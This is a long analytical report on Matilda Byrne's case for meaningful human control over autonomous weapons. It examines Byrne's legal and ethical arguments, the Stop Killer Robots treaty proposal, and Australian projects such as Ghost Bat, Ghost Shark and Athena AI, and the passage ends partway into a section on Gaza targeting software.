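# Matilda Byrne on meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

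## Who Matilda Byrne is and what they mean by meaningful human control

Matilda Byrne is a disarmament campaigner and university teacher in Australia who argues that a human must control each use of force by a weapon, and that states should agree to a treaty requiring this. Byrne coordinates the Australian branch of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition formed in 2012. The branch is based at SafeGround, a small non-profit that works to reduce the harm caused by old and new weapons. According to SafeGround's short biography, *Matilda Byrne*, Byrne joined the organisation's committee in 2015 as a student, worked on communications and served as secretary. Byrne became coordinator at the beginning of 2019, when SafeGround took over leadership of the campaign in Australia.

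Byrne has also taught at RMIT University in Melbourne as a sessional academic, in subjects including global governance, disarmament and autonomous weapons, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Matilda Byrne* (2023). SafeGround's biography gives the subject of Byrne's doctoral research as humanitarian intervention, which has no direct bearing on who controls a weapon. The host of SafeGround's podcast *Unpacking Australia's Arms Industry* (2025) described the research as a study of the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and comparable crimes.

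Byrne's writing on human control is mostly campaign writing: articles for SafeGround and for news and foreign-policy sites, and a report on the Australian situation, *Australia Out of the Loop* (Caldwell and Byrne, 2020), which Byrne also edited. The nearest thing to an academic publication is *Autonomous Weapons Must Be Controlled Urgently* (Byrne, 2024), an August 2024 policy brief for the University of Melbourne's Initiative for Peacebuilding. It argued that Australia should use that September's UN Summit of the Future to advocate a new legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations Association of Australia's *Communique from a Roundtable on the Summit of the Future* (2024), the brief was one of six that contributed to a meeting of diplomats, academics and peace groups in Canberra. The communique also called on Australia to support negotiations for a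 binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, though that wording is the roundtable's, not Byrne's.

### Weapons, law and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, finds and attacks targets based on what its sensors detect. Many others borrow the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict. Article 36 (2024), a British non-profit, quotes that definition as covering any system that, once a person has activated or launched it, will "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Byrne's own description emphasises the sensor. In Declassified Australia's *Australia Pushes Ahead in the AI Arms Race* (2024), Byrne described weapons that apply force because of a heat imprint, a face or an acoustic signature, with no direct human input.

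This definition excludes drones that a pilot flies by remote control and aircraft that only fly themselves. Byrne objects to autonomy in what the field calls the critical functions. Byrne's 2023 article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons*, lists these as identifying, selecting and attacking targets. The articles often describe self-steering vehicles as a worrying trend, but the human control Byrne demands is over targeting.

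International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction means telling civilians from fighters and aiming only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution means taking feasible care, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the facts change. All three require judgments about a particular situation, and much of Byrne's case depends on the claim that a machine cannot make them.

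States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms through separate protocols. The Group of Governmental Experts, which now holds these talks, decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its current mandate expires at the end of 2026.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into these talks from outside government. Two Italian scholars, Amoroso and Tamburrini, credit the organisation Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the discussion. Their paper *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* traces the idea to a series of papers that Article 36 circulated from 2013, which argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. The original proposal was quite demanding, because general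 supervision of a weapons programme would not satisfy it.

Governments took up the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the Red Cross (ICRC) law blog, observed that supporters and opponents of the weapons both accepted some degree of human control, but that no international definition existed. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed the deadlock in large part on states' insistence on using this principle to separate acceptable weapons from "killer robots". Anyone who bases a treaty on the phrase, as Byrne does, therefore needs to be able to say what it requires.

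### Four elements of control

Stop Killer Robots defines "meaningful" control as whatever degree of control is enough to reduce the operational and ethical hazards and to let existing law apply in substance, a definition SafeGround reproduces in its primer, *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The definition specifies what the control has to achieve but not how much control is needed to achieve it. Byrne and the campaign also ask for roughly four more specific things: human judgment over targets, limits on time and area, predictability, and accountability. Byrne does not set these out as a list, and some are more Byrne's own than others.

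Human judgment over targets means that a person chooses what the weapon attacks and decides whether to attack at all. Byrne states this element more often than any other. In February 2021, Byrne (2021) asked for control over lethal force "specifically in the selecting of targets (humans)" and in the decision to attack or hold back. That June, in *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, Byrne (2021) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human control. Byrne's wording was more exact by December 2024. In *Taking Action to Stop Killer Robots*, Byrne (2024) objected that with such weapons no human decides exactly when force will be used or against what. Most recently, in *Red Lines & AI Warfare*, Byrne (2026) added "where" to what an operator should determine.

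Limits on time and area mean that someone confines the weapon to a known place for a known period, so that the decision to launch it still covers what it does afterwards. The clear statement of this requirement comes from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, whose guide for policy makers is the source of the treaty pages in SafeGround's primer. Those pages would prohibit systems whose location and duration of operation nobody can limit. Byrne's articles of June 2021 and December 2024 contain no such limit. The "when" and "where" of her 2026 article come close, but they describe the choice of a particular strike, which a weapon confined to a set area and period may still make itself.

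Predictability means that the user can foresee what will set the weapon off. The campaign's guide again turns this into a rule, proposing a ban on systems if nobody can predict or understand the circumstances that will trigger them. In their own remarks, Byrne treats unpredictability as a danger but does not propose a test for it. In a 2020 interview, whose transcript SafeGround published as *Matilda Byrne on Australia's position on Killer Robots* (2025), Byrne spoke of a "black box", meaning that the person who deploys the weapon cannot know how it reaches its decisions and so cannot foresee its errors. The June 2021 article also mentions the black box, along with opposing algorithms that set off feedback loops in each other, but there Byrne was relaying the summary of a roundtable at the Australian National University, whose participants included officials, military officers and people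 from industry.

Accountability means that after an unlawful attack there is a person who can properly answer for it. In SafeGround's 2020 interview, Byrne based the argument for accountability on the black box, because the law has trouble holding a commander responsible for an error the commander could not have foreseen. Australia's Department of Defence had responded to ethical concerns by pointing out that the chain of command retains accountability. In a 2023 article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Byrne replied that this missed the core of the issue. The department's answer would mostly have met a demand for a responsible officer, but Byrne evidently also wants a human to make the decision about the target, and naming someone to take the blame does not replace that decision.

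These elements are hard to reconcile. Read strictly, human judgment over targets requires a person to choose the target, time and place of each strike. No autonomous weapon could meet that standard, because by Byrne's definition it attacks without anyone having chosen those things. Yet Byrne's 2024 article proposes to ban only some autonomous weapons, among them the ones "that cannot be used with meaningful human control", which implies that others can be. For those, control has to mean something looser than choosing each target, probably limits on place, duration and triggers.

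The most charitable way to reconcile the two standards is to apply them to different targets, as the word "humans" in Byrne's February 2021 sentence suggests. On this reading, a person must choose any human target, but for an object such as a radar or an incoming missile, it may be enough that someone has set tight limits on the weapon and understands what it will react to. Byrne does not put it this way, but it fits the treaty that Byrne now supports.

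### From a single ban to a treaty in parts

As SafeGround presents it, the campaign's version of that treaty has three parts. The first is a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, covering all weapons that use sensors to detect and engage targets. The second prohibits autonomous weapons that target people and those that nobody can use with meaningful human control. The third would place all remaining weapons of this kind under "positive obligations", which are duties to take certain actions. The guide names three kinds of positive obligation, concerning decision-making, technology and operations, but gives little detail about them.

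If a weapon picks its targets by sensor and is for use against people, the treaty would ban it, however reliable it is. If it is for use against objects, the treaty would ban it unless its user can restrict where and for how long it operates and can understand what will trigger it. A weapon for use against objects that meets these conditions would be lawful, but the state using it would have to keep to the duties of control.

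Byrne has repeatedly endorsed this structure. The June 2021 article called for an instrument that "combines prohibitions and positive obligations to preserve meaningful human control". In December 2024 Byrne named both prohibitions. The campaign regards weapons that target people as "particularly abhorrent", and Byrne singled out the ban on them in SafeGround's 2025 podcast before mentioning the further rules needed to keep human control over force. The detailed tests of place, duration and predictability come from the campaign rather than from Byrne.

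The two prohibitions rest on different grounds. Byrne opposes the use of autonomous weapons against people because of what the campaign calls digital dehumanisation. In the 2024 article for Declassified Australia, Byrne explained this as reducing people to data points in a way that harms them and undermines their humanity and rights. Better sensors would not remove that objection. The ban on uncontrollable weapons is more practical, and a weapon could stop falling under it if engineers found ways to confine it or make it easier to understand.

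A ban on uncontrollable weapons is only as clear as the notion of meaningful human control, which states have not managed to define. The ban on targeting people does not need that notion, which seems a real advantage for negotiators. But it is also vague, because a weapon that attacks vehicles will usually kill whoever is inside, and the words "target people" do not settle whether the ban covers such a weapon.

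In a 2020 SafeGround interview, Byrne sought a simpler measure, a single treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Byrne cited the precedent of blinding lasers, which states prohibited in 1995 through a protocol to the CCW. Critics feared that a ban would hold back autonomous technology in general, but Byrne answered that laser technology had kept advancing after 1995.

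Two versions of SafeGround's campaign page show the change. The older one, *Fully autonomous weapons*, is undated but lists events up to September 2021. It describes weapons that act "independent of any human in the decision making process" and calls for a pre-emptive ban. The December 2024 page, under Byrne's name, keeps much of the surrounding text, but it describes weapons that act on sensor data in place of direct human inputs, and it calls for the two specific prohibitions instead of a pre-emptive ban.

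The shift was gradual. In February 2021 Byrne still wanted a legal standard to prohibit AI in weapons that select and fire autonomously. In a June article they called for prohibitions together with positive obligations, but still referred to a ban, and a SafeGround webinar that September was titled "The Urgent Need for a Killer Robot Ban". Byrne's position probably changed because it became harder to call a ban "pre-emptive" as armies began to field weapons with more and more autonomous functions. The change also brought Byrne close to the position of the Red Cross. In an advocacy paper of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) explained that it does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons, only to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones.

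The newer proposal is less strict in one respect, because it allows some autonomous weapons to stay in use, but it is harder to evade. Suppose a soldier launches a weapon into a wide area and leaves it to find its own targets. A state could argue that a ban on weapons with no human in the decision does not apply, because a human decided to launch it. That argument would fail under the newer proposal, which makes a weapon unlawful if it targets people or if nobody can limit where and for how long it searches for targets.

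## The 2020 case for a human decision: judgment and accountability

Byrne set out the case for human control most fully in 2020, in *Australia Out of the Loop*, which Sarah Caldwell wrote and Byrne edited, and in an interview that John Rodsted recorded for SafeGround's podcast. The two overlap a good deal, but only the interview gives Byrne's own words.

Byrne's arguments about distinction and proportionality are mostly claims about what machines cannot do, so they can become outdated as the technology improves. So can much of the accountability argument, which assumes that nobody can predict how an AI system will behave. The objection to letting a machine decide to kill does not depend on the technology, and Byrne told Rodsted that it was one of the most compelling objections.

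### Telling a child from a fighter

Rodsted asked whether anyone could program autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war perfectly, and Byrne said no. Byrne's example was a child playing in the street who picks up a gun for two seconds, wondering what it is. A person would understand that the child is not a combatant, but Byrne thought a machine could not, because such contextual knowledge is hard to specify or quantify. Caldwell used nearly the same case and explained more clearly how a machine could make this mistake. If engineers program a weapon to recognise guns and treat whoever carries one as a combatant, it may attack the child. Caldwell concluded that the knowledge a person would use here "cannot be programmed".

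That works against a weapon with one crude rule, but less well against a system that has learned from a very large number of images and processes the whole scene, including the person's size and actions. Such systems are far better now than in 2020, and one would probably recognise a small child holding a rifle, so "cannot" looks too strong in 2026. In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) do not rule out that autonomous weapons could come to distinguish civilians from combatants more accurately than people do.

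Other versions of the example remain more convincing. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) describes a system that treats groups of armed men as targets, although in some cultures men carry rifles for hunting or at festivities. Another system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, although migrant workers also use them heavily. Better cameras would not fix either mistake, because both come from what the designers assumed about the enemy. The risk is greatest when fighters wear no uniform.

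Byrne heard a more technical version of the worry while hosting another podcast episode, SafeGround's *Lizzie Silver on the Tech Perspective* (2020). Silver, a data scientist, described an experiment in which researchers overlaid a picture of a cat with elephant skin. People still saw a cat, but the AI classified it as an elephant, because texture alone had been enough to recognise elephants in training. Silver worried that good test results might not carry over to the battlefield, because enemies deliberately change how things look, for example with new camouflage or by dressing as civilians. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but enemies still have reason to try to fool it.

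Byrne also suggested in 2020 that states were holding back mainly because they had not found a way to make such weapons look lawful. That restraint has not lasted. Powell reports in *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban* that militaries have deployed autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Gaza, Sudan, the Red Sea, Ukraine and the conflict between the US and Iran.

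This doesn't show that the weapons can tell civilians from fighters. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries typically use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Militaries therefore mostly avoid using them in streets like the one in Byrne's example, where a child picks up a gun, although the ICRC warns that these limits are loosening.

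The ICRC also makes a legal argument that would apply even to a very accurate weapon. It holds that the law of armed conflict presupposes human judgment about the particular situation, so the people who plan and carry out an attack must decide for themselves whether it is lawful. But Shany and Shereshevsky cite the scholar Eric Talbot Jensen, who argues that the law does not require direct human control over weapons, and they themselves find it hard to identify a rule that explicitly requires it.

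### Weighing civilian harm against military gain

Byrne told Rodsted that judging proportionality takes knowledge of the whole conflict and involves values that are "not quantifiable", which makes it practically impossible for a machine. Caldwell relied instead on Australia's military law manual, which requires a commander "to weigh" the military value of an operation against possible harm, and took the word "weigh" as a sign that the judgment is inherently human.

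I would not put much on that word: the manual dates from 2006, when nobody but a human commander could have done the weighing.

Byrne's point about numbers is better, but it proves less than it seems to. Commanders also have to compare a destroyed radar with a dead family without numbers to measure one against the other. Byrne's argument therefore works only if people alone can compare things without quantifying them. That was easier to assume in 2020 than it is now, when a language model can produce a reasoned comparison in words. The comparison may not be any good, and its quality is hard to test because officers and lawyers can disagree about how much harm is excessive.

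The point about knowledge seems stronger. A weapon flying over a battlefield may have no information about the commander's plan, or about a ceasefire that starts in an hour. Many soldiers lack that information too, and armies deal with this by having someone better informed do the weighing first. The ICRC accepts a version of this for autonomous weapons. The commander would have to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints. The machine would then never have to do the weighing that Byrne thought impossible, but armies could use it only in situations that required little weighing.

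The third duty is precaution. Caldwell simply asserted that human control is the only way to ensure enough of it. Byrne did not discuss precaution in the interview.

### The A$9 million ethics project and the painted van

In her other well-known example, Byrne attacked a five-year, A$9 million study that the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra launched in March 2019. The University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) gives the study's aim as embedding ethics and law into autonomous defence systems, "such as self-driving military vehicles". The study had support from Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre that brings together the Department of Defence, universities and arms companies. One of the study's leaders, the law scholar Rain Liivoja, argued that in some high-risk circumstances autonomous systems might be more reliable than people and so save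 lives.

The other leader, Jai Galliott, had signed an open letter calling for a ban but changed his mind in 2015. Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons* describes the researchers' plan to survey Defence personnel about what they expected from autonomous weapons and to have ethicists and lawyers work alongside programmers at the design stage. Some of the questions were modest, such as whether a display should label a possible target with a percentage or a green box, and how to stop soldiers from shooting at whatever the software suggests.

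Byrne told Rodsted that the project was about how to "embed ethics into killer robots", and called it bizarre and "quite appalling". Her description is harsher than the university's, which covers military machines in general. But Galliott did tell Computerworld that with autonomous weapons the human would be "very distant from any effect".

Caldwell called the project the most worrying of the centre's initiatives but approved of another, which would advise operators on the legal and ethical aspects of fire support. So the objection was to letting software make the decision, not to putting law into software.

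The red cross example came from the project's supporters, who Byrne said had publicly claimed they would teach the machine not to fire on a red cross symbol. Byrne replied that a terrorist group could paint the symbol on its van and be "suddenly immune".

The example shows that a weapon with a fixed rule is easy to exploit. But the weapon's mistake here is to hold its fire, and the immediate harm is mainly to the army that deployed it. Civilians are endangered less directly, because if fighters keep misusing the emblem, the army will be tempted to relax the rule, and real ambulances will then be less safe. Fighters can play the same trick on soldiers, and the law already forbids it. A soldier might notice armed men climbing out of the van, but so might a system that detects more than the emblem.

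There may also be a technical fix. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that machines could read across several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to guard against misuse. It could protect hospitals and medics if someone reliable controlled who received it. It would not help the child in Byrne's example, because ordinary civilians carry no emblem. Byrne's van example depends more on the technology of 2020 than her other examples do.

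### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Byrne's accountability argument starts from the fact that nobody can hold a robot accountable, which leaves victims without recourse. As Byrne described the law, the person who deployed the robot is responsible if they could foresee a breach and did nothing to prevent it. But if the weapon is a black box, that person could not foresee the breach, so nobody is accountable for the weapon's errors.

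Caldwell added the two elements that criminal lawyers look for. The guilty act, or *actus reus*, is the unlawful deed, such as killing a civilian. The guilty mind, or *mens rea*, is the mental state that makes the deed a crime, such as intending the death. A machine can carry out the act but has no mind, so it cannot be guilty. In the interview, Rodsted brought up these terms after Byrne had explained the gap.

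Caldwell also wrote that the weapons would "most certainly commit criminal acts". This is hard to reconcile with this test, since an act without a guilty mind is normally not a crime. The difficulty helps the argument, however. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes, but if the weapon commits no crime, there may be nothing for the commander to be liable for. That problem would remain even if engineers made the weapon completely transparent.

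The claim about foresight is weaker. Caldwell quoted a rule that a commander is accountable only with "actual constructive knowledge" of the crime, but the relevant heading in the source, Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), reads "Actual or Constructive Knowledge", so Caldwell seems to have dropped the "or". Constructive knowledge means what a person should have known. In a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Killer robots*, Human Rights Watch gave the standard as "knew or should have known", though it still expected commanders to escape liability in most cases. A commander who ignored tests in which the weapon often misidentified people would have trouble claiming that its next mistake was unforeseeable.

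People can also foresee a failure without understanding its cause, as when a doctor knows how often a drug causes a side effect but not why. The black box alone is therefore not enough to support Byrne's conclusion. Silver's point about enemies who change their appearance supports it better, because it gives a reason to distrust the error rates a commander would rely on.

The argument also does not cover every autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* counts mines, which have simple pressure or magnetic triggers, among the oldest autonomous weapons. The argument does not apply to them because whoever lays a mine knows exactly what will set it off.

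Byrne's premise still holds up for weapons that do run on opaque AI. The Forge's *Moral Machines on the Battlefield*, on an Australian Defence site, accepts that the reasoning of such systems can be opaque even to their designers, and that this creates a "responsibility gap". The ICRC instead concludes that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, and so prohibited under existing law, if its user cannot understand or predict what it will do. On that view, users who don't understand a weapon have a reason not to launch it, and their ignorance would be a poor excuse if they did.

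Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the UN Security Council that AI has no human conscience, "nor can it be held accountable", in a speech quoted by Asia Times. A common objection is that the machine does not need to be accountable, because the people who build and deploy the weapon remain responsible. States in the CCW have declared that humans must retain responsibility "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", as Opinio Juris' *De-Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* places responsibility with the people and parties who direct the hostilities, and Galliott would also hold programmers partly responsible.

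This shows who has the duty, but not whether a court could convict any of them. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute itself asks which humans count, and how accountability works when many of them contribute at different stages. If the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander all took reasonable care and the weapon still killed civilians, a criminal court might well find nobody guilty.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that this is also true of honest mistakes by soldiers, so the gap is not unique to machines. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes both Heller's optimism about the weapons' accuracy and the idea that mistakes in war must leave such gaps.

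The accountability gap Byrne describes is real, but it mainly concerns the criminal guilt of individuals. Shany and Shereshevsky leave responsibility out of their argument, but they cite scholars who would hold states, commanders or developers liable, in one case through a new regime of "war torts". States could also make it an offence to deploy a weapon whose behaviour the user cannot predict. The gap is a good reason for new law, but it does not by itself show that the law should be a ban.

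### Dignity and the choice not to shoot

Caldwell argued in 2020 that delegating a decision to kill would breach human dignity, even if a machine could make ethical judgments. This objection would apply even if the weapons made fewer errors than soldiers. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that proponents of military AI already promise greater accuracy and better compliance with the law. Byrne did not use the word "dignity" in the interview, but said that a human "has to control this question of life and death".

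The argument still has prominent supporters. According to the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), Pope Leo XIV warned in May 2026 that letting machines make decisions about force undermines the basis for justifying any war.

Caldwell did not really explain why it is worse to die by an algorithm's decision than by a soldier's. Caldwell wrote that machines do not appreciate the value of life, but the same is true of artillery shells. Shany and Shereshevsky similarly argue that if people program and deploy a weapon to attack lawful targets, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier who fires. An appeal to compassion only partly answers these objections, because soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty.

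In their own argument, they accept that autonomous weapons might comply with the law as well as soldiers do, or better. They start from the fact that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. They borrow a story from the philosopher Michael Walzer about George Orwell in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, although shooting him would have been lawful.

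Shany and Shereshevsky think something important is lost when an autonomous weapon would fire and no one can choose not to, whether out of mercy or on a whim. They also fear that armies would move from using force selectively to using all the force the law allows.

Byrne came close to this idea in the interview, saying that soldiers might refuse an order to fire on a hundred thousand protesters in a square, but that robots have no conscience. Byrne's example differs from Orwell's because shooting the protesters would be a crime, whereas Orwell's man was a lawful target.

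One difficulty is that an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not see the people it may hit either. The crew can still refuse to fire, but so can the officer who launches the drone. Shany and Shereshevsky's objection that the weapon's outcomes are predetermined is also in some tension with Byrne's accountability argument, which holds that nobody can foresee what the weapon will do. Both can be true, since people may be unable either to change an outcome or to foresee it, but a campaigner who uses both arguments should explain how they fit together.

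Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that the objection would weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back as people do. Their argument therefore depends a little on technology. Caldwell's unqualified claim about dignity does not depend on technology, but Caldwell gives less reasoning for it.

Caldwell went further and argued that the weapons are already unlawful under the Martens clause, an old provision that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases no treaty covers. Caldwell cited an open letter from AI experts as evidence of public conscience. An Ipsos poll reported by Computerworld would have been better evidence, since it found that 59 per cent of Australians surveyed opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 15 per cent supported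 it. Shany and Shereshevsky think that the clause might support a requirement of human control, but they note that its scope is contested and find it difficult to say that existing law prohibits the weapons. For now, the dignity argument supports writing a new treaty more strongly than it supports the claim that existing law is enough.

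## Australian weapons projects and limits on area, time and targets

Most of Byrne's arguments about particular Australian weapons appear in three Declassified Australia articles, *Killing by Algorithm* (August 2023) and two others published in June 2024 and February 2026. The articles name largely the same companies and make nearly the same complaint, that Australia is putting more and more autonomy into weapons without any rule on how far it may go.

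For nearly all of these projects, the evidence shows only that no rule protects the human decision, though Byrne sometimes writes as if the projects were already removing it.

### Swarms, area and time

DefendTex, a company in Melbourne, makes the Drone 40, a small quadcopter that a soldier can fire from a grenade launcher. Australia sent 300 of them to Ukraine in 2022. Crane (2021), in *DefendTex Drone40 40mm Autonomous Mini Quadcopter UAS/UAV Drone Munition*, quoted an earlier report that several drones can fly together using sensor data from one of them, and that the drone does "most of the flying, identifying and tracking of targets" by itself, a list that does not include deciding to attack.

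In a 2023 article, Byrne objected to the swarming technology DefendTex was developing. A swarm moves as a connected group while it finds targets, and Byrne argued that its operators could not adequately control it without limits on area and duration. Byrne also suggested that a treaty could regulate how long and over what area armies use such weapons, but has discussed these limits without the campaign's detailed tests.

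The article does not explain why area and time matter so much, but the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less of what it meets is covered by an officer's judgment. Suppose an officer studies pictures of a road, sees only army trucks and launches a swarm. For the next few minutes, the officer's judgment covers most of what the swarm will meet. Two hours later, there may be buses of evacuees on the road, or the soldiers may have surrendered, and nobody has made any judgment about them. The same problem arises if the swarm flies over a hill to a village the officer hasn't looked at.

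Byrne gives no figures, so this report uses its own for illustration. A weapon active over 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes covers one sixth of a square-kilometre-hour. One active over 100 square kilometres for 6 hours covers 600 square-kilometre-hours, which is 3,600 times as much. If unforeseen encounters rise in proportion, at a rate of one per 60 square-kilometre-hours, the first weapon would have about one in every 360 launches and the second about ten in every launch.

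The assumption of proportionality is crude. A single drone sees only a small patch of ground at once, so it would not have a hundred times the encounters in a hundred times the area. The assumption fits better for a swarm large enough to watch the whole area, which is a reason to worry about swarms in particular. The officer's information also gets worse with time, so the sixth hour is probably more dangerous than the first. Location matters too, since a market street has far more surprises per square kilometre than the open sea.

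Weapons differ greatly in how far and how long they can fly. Byrne's June 2024 article for Declassified Australia mentions the Owl, an Australian munition that can travel 200 kilometres and circle for 30 minutes. Skyborne Technologies, a Brisbane company, has been developing a glide bomb that flies at most 2.4 kilometres, which takes about a minute and a half. Range and flight time don't determine who chooses the target. But if software chose it, the Owl would have far more opportunity to encounter something nobody had considered.

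The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, makes the technical case for such limits. It draws on experience with civilian robots and concludes that limiting an autonomous system's task, surroundings, time and area makes the results of using it more predictable. Some unpredictability always remains because the surroundings trigger the weapon, and machine learning adds more.

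Limits on area and time leave fewer chances for a mistake, but they don't change how the weapon reacts each time. Limits on the type of target reduce the risk on each occasion, since a weapon that attacks only tanks has fewer ways to mistake a civilian for a target. This is one practical advantage of the ban on systems that target people.

A person can also choose a swarm's targets. Defense and Munitions describes a demonstration in Florida in which one operator assigned targets to three drones and authorised the strikes, while software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. That would satisfy even a strict reading of Byrne's standard. Meeting it would be much harder with three hundred drones, because one person could not seriously assess that many targets at once. There is no evidence that DefendTex's swarms would operate without a person choosing targets and authorising strikes,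 but Byrne's point is that no Australian rule requires one to do so.

### Armed robots and Athena AI

Byrne wrote in 2023 that two Queensland companies were making weapons that "skirt moral and ethical red lines". Cyborg Dynamics' Warfighter is a tracked ground robot that can carry a machine gun or antitank missiles. Skyborne's Cerberus is a 10-kilogram grenade-firing drone that a soldier carries in a backpack. Byrne argued that the people who control such weapons must be able to understand and evaluate the surroundings.

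Both weapons have an operator. According to Shephard Media's *Return of the Cyborg, this time with missiles*, a fibre-optic cable links the missile-carrying Warfighter to a control station up to 5.5 kilometres away. Slides by Skyborne's chief executive, Michael Creagh, show a control unit for the Cerberus with separate controls for aiming, firing and safety. The slides also list target recognition among the Warfighter's onboard systems and onboard AI among the Cerberus's features. An engineer could presumably connect the recognition software to the trigger, which Byrne wants a rule to prevent.

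Byrne worries most about the software Athena AI, a joint venture of the two companies. In 2023 Byrne described it as a system to "track, identify and select targets" and called it a dangerous step towards fully autonomous weapons. Its developers describe almost the opposite purpose. According to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), Athena warns an operator about people and objects that the operator is not allowed to attack, such as civilians, the wounded and soldiers who are surrendering. Lawyers and ethicists helped write a 70-page framework for it, and humans keep the legal and ethical responsibility for decisions.

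The developers do not fully agree on what the software is for. Stephen Bornstein of Cyborg Dynamics told Bradley (2021), in *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*, that it should help a person take a "tactical pause". Creagh, who was also a director of Athena, presented it to the Army as a way to shorten the time between detecting a target and hitting it. Marking everyone who may not be shot also narrows down who may be, so the same labels could serve either purpose, depending on how soldiers use them.

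Byrne's case became somewhat stronger in 2026. By then, Byrne reported, an American company had bought Athena AI, which now operated as Sightline Intelligence, and the makers were advertising its software as part of the Warfighter. The recognition software and the gun were now on one machine, though that does not show that the machine fires without a person.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether such labels influence the person who fires. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, they showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person who might be holding a rifle or a camera, or a gun or a phone. The cadets clicked a mouse to shoot. Some films had correct labels imitating those of software like Athena, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to the cadets' choices.

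This is weak evidence against the fear that soldiers simply do what the software indicates, and equally weak evidence against the developers' hope that labels will make them more careful. But the scenes were simple, and the cadets could rely on what they saw. An operator watching a car move through a crowded city has less information to judge by and may rely on the software more.

Australian policy does not specify how much a person must decide. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which came out a month after Byrne's last article, mentions a "human in the loop" only as one example of a control model. An accountable officer must make sure the control model is appropriate. The policy requires legal reviews and risk controls, but it sets no general limit on area, duration or type of target.

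### Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark

The two largest projects Byrne names are the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed combat aircraft that Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, and the Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine from the American company Anduril. Byrne objects to the lack of regulation and to Australia's growing dependence on American arms companies. Byrne's articles do not show that either machine chooses its own targets.

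There is good evidence that a human made the decision to fire when a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a missile in December 2025. Boeing (2025) called this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but by its own account a crewed fighter identified and tracked the target, and the Ghost Bat moved into position and then received authorisation to engage from a crewed surveillance plane. In evidence quoted in Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, an Air Force commander called the aircraft semi-autonomous and said "we always have a person in control of it". In this test, the Ghost Bat seems to have used autonomy mainly for flying.

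That describes current practice, which can change without anyone breaking a rule. Byrne's complaint that limits are missing therefore still applies to the Ghost Bat, although readers can learn little about who decides to shoot from the term "autonomous aircraft".

The Ghost Shark is a more difficult case. *Fleet of Ghost Sharks set to patrol our waters* (2025), from Defence's research arm, DSTG, puts the fleet's cost at A$1.7 billion and lists its roles as intelligence, surveillance and strike. A crew could assign a target before the vehicle leaves port, so a strike role does not mean that the vehicle picks the target. But radio travels badly through seawater, so supervising an attack as it happens would be much harder than with an aircraft. The ethicist Deane-Peter Baker made the general point to Powell that keeping a human in the loop requires a reliable communications link.

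Limits on area, time and target would matter more for the Ghost Shark than for any other weapon Byrne names. Anduril describes it as a long-range vehicle for persistent missions, so a judgment made at launch could be days old by the time of an attack. There are fewer civilians at sea than in a city, but merchant ships use the same waters. Public evidence does not show that the Ghost Shark would attack without a human decision, but a written rule seems most urgent for this project.

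### Lavender and Gospel

Byrne also cites the software that Israel has used in Gaza as an example. The June 2024 article says that three tools, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, "suggest, select or monitor human targets". In 2026 Byrne described Lavender and Gospel as producing lists of individuals en masse from AI-generated ratings.

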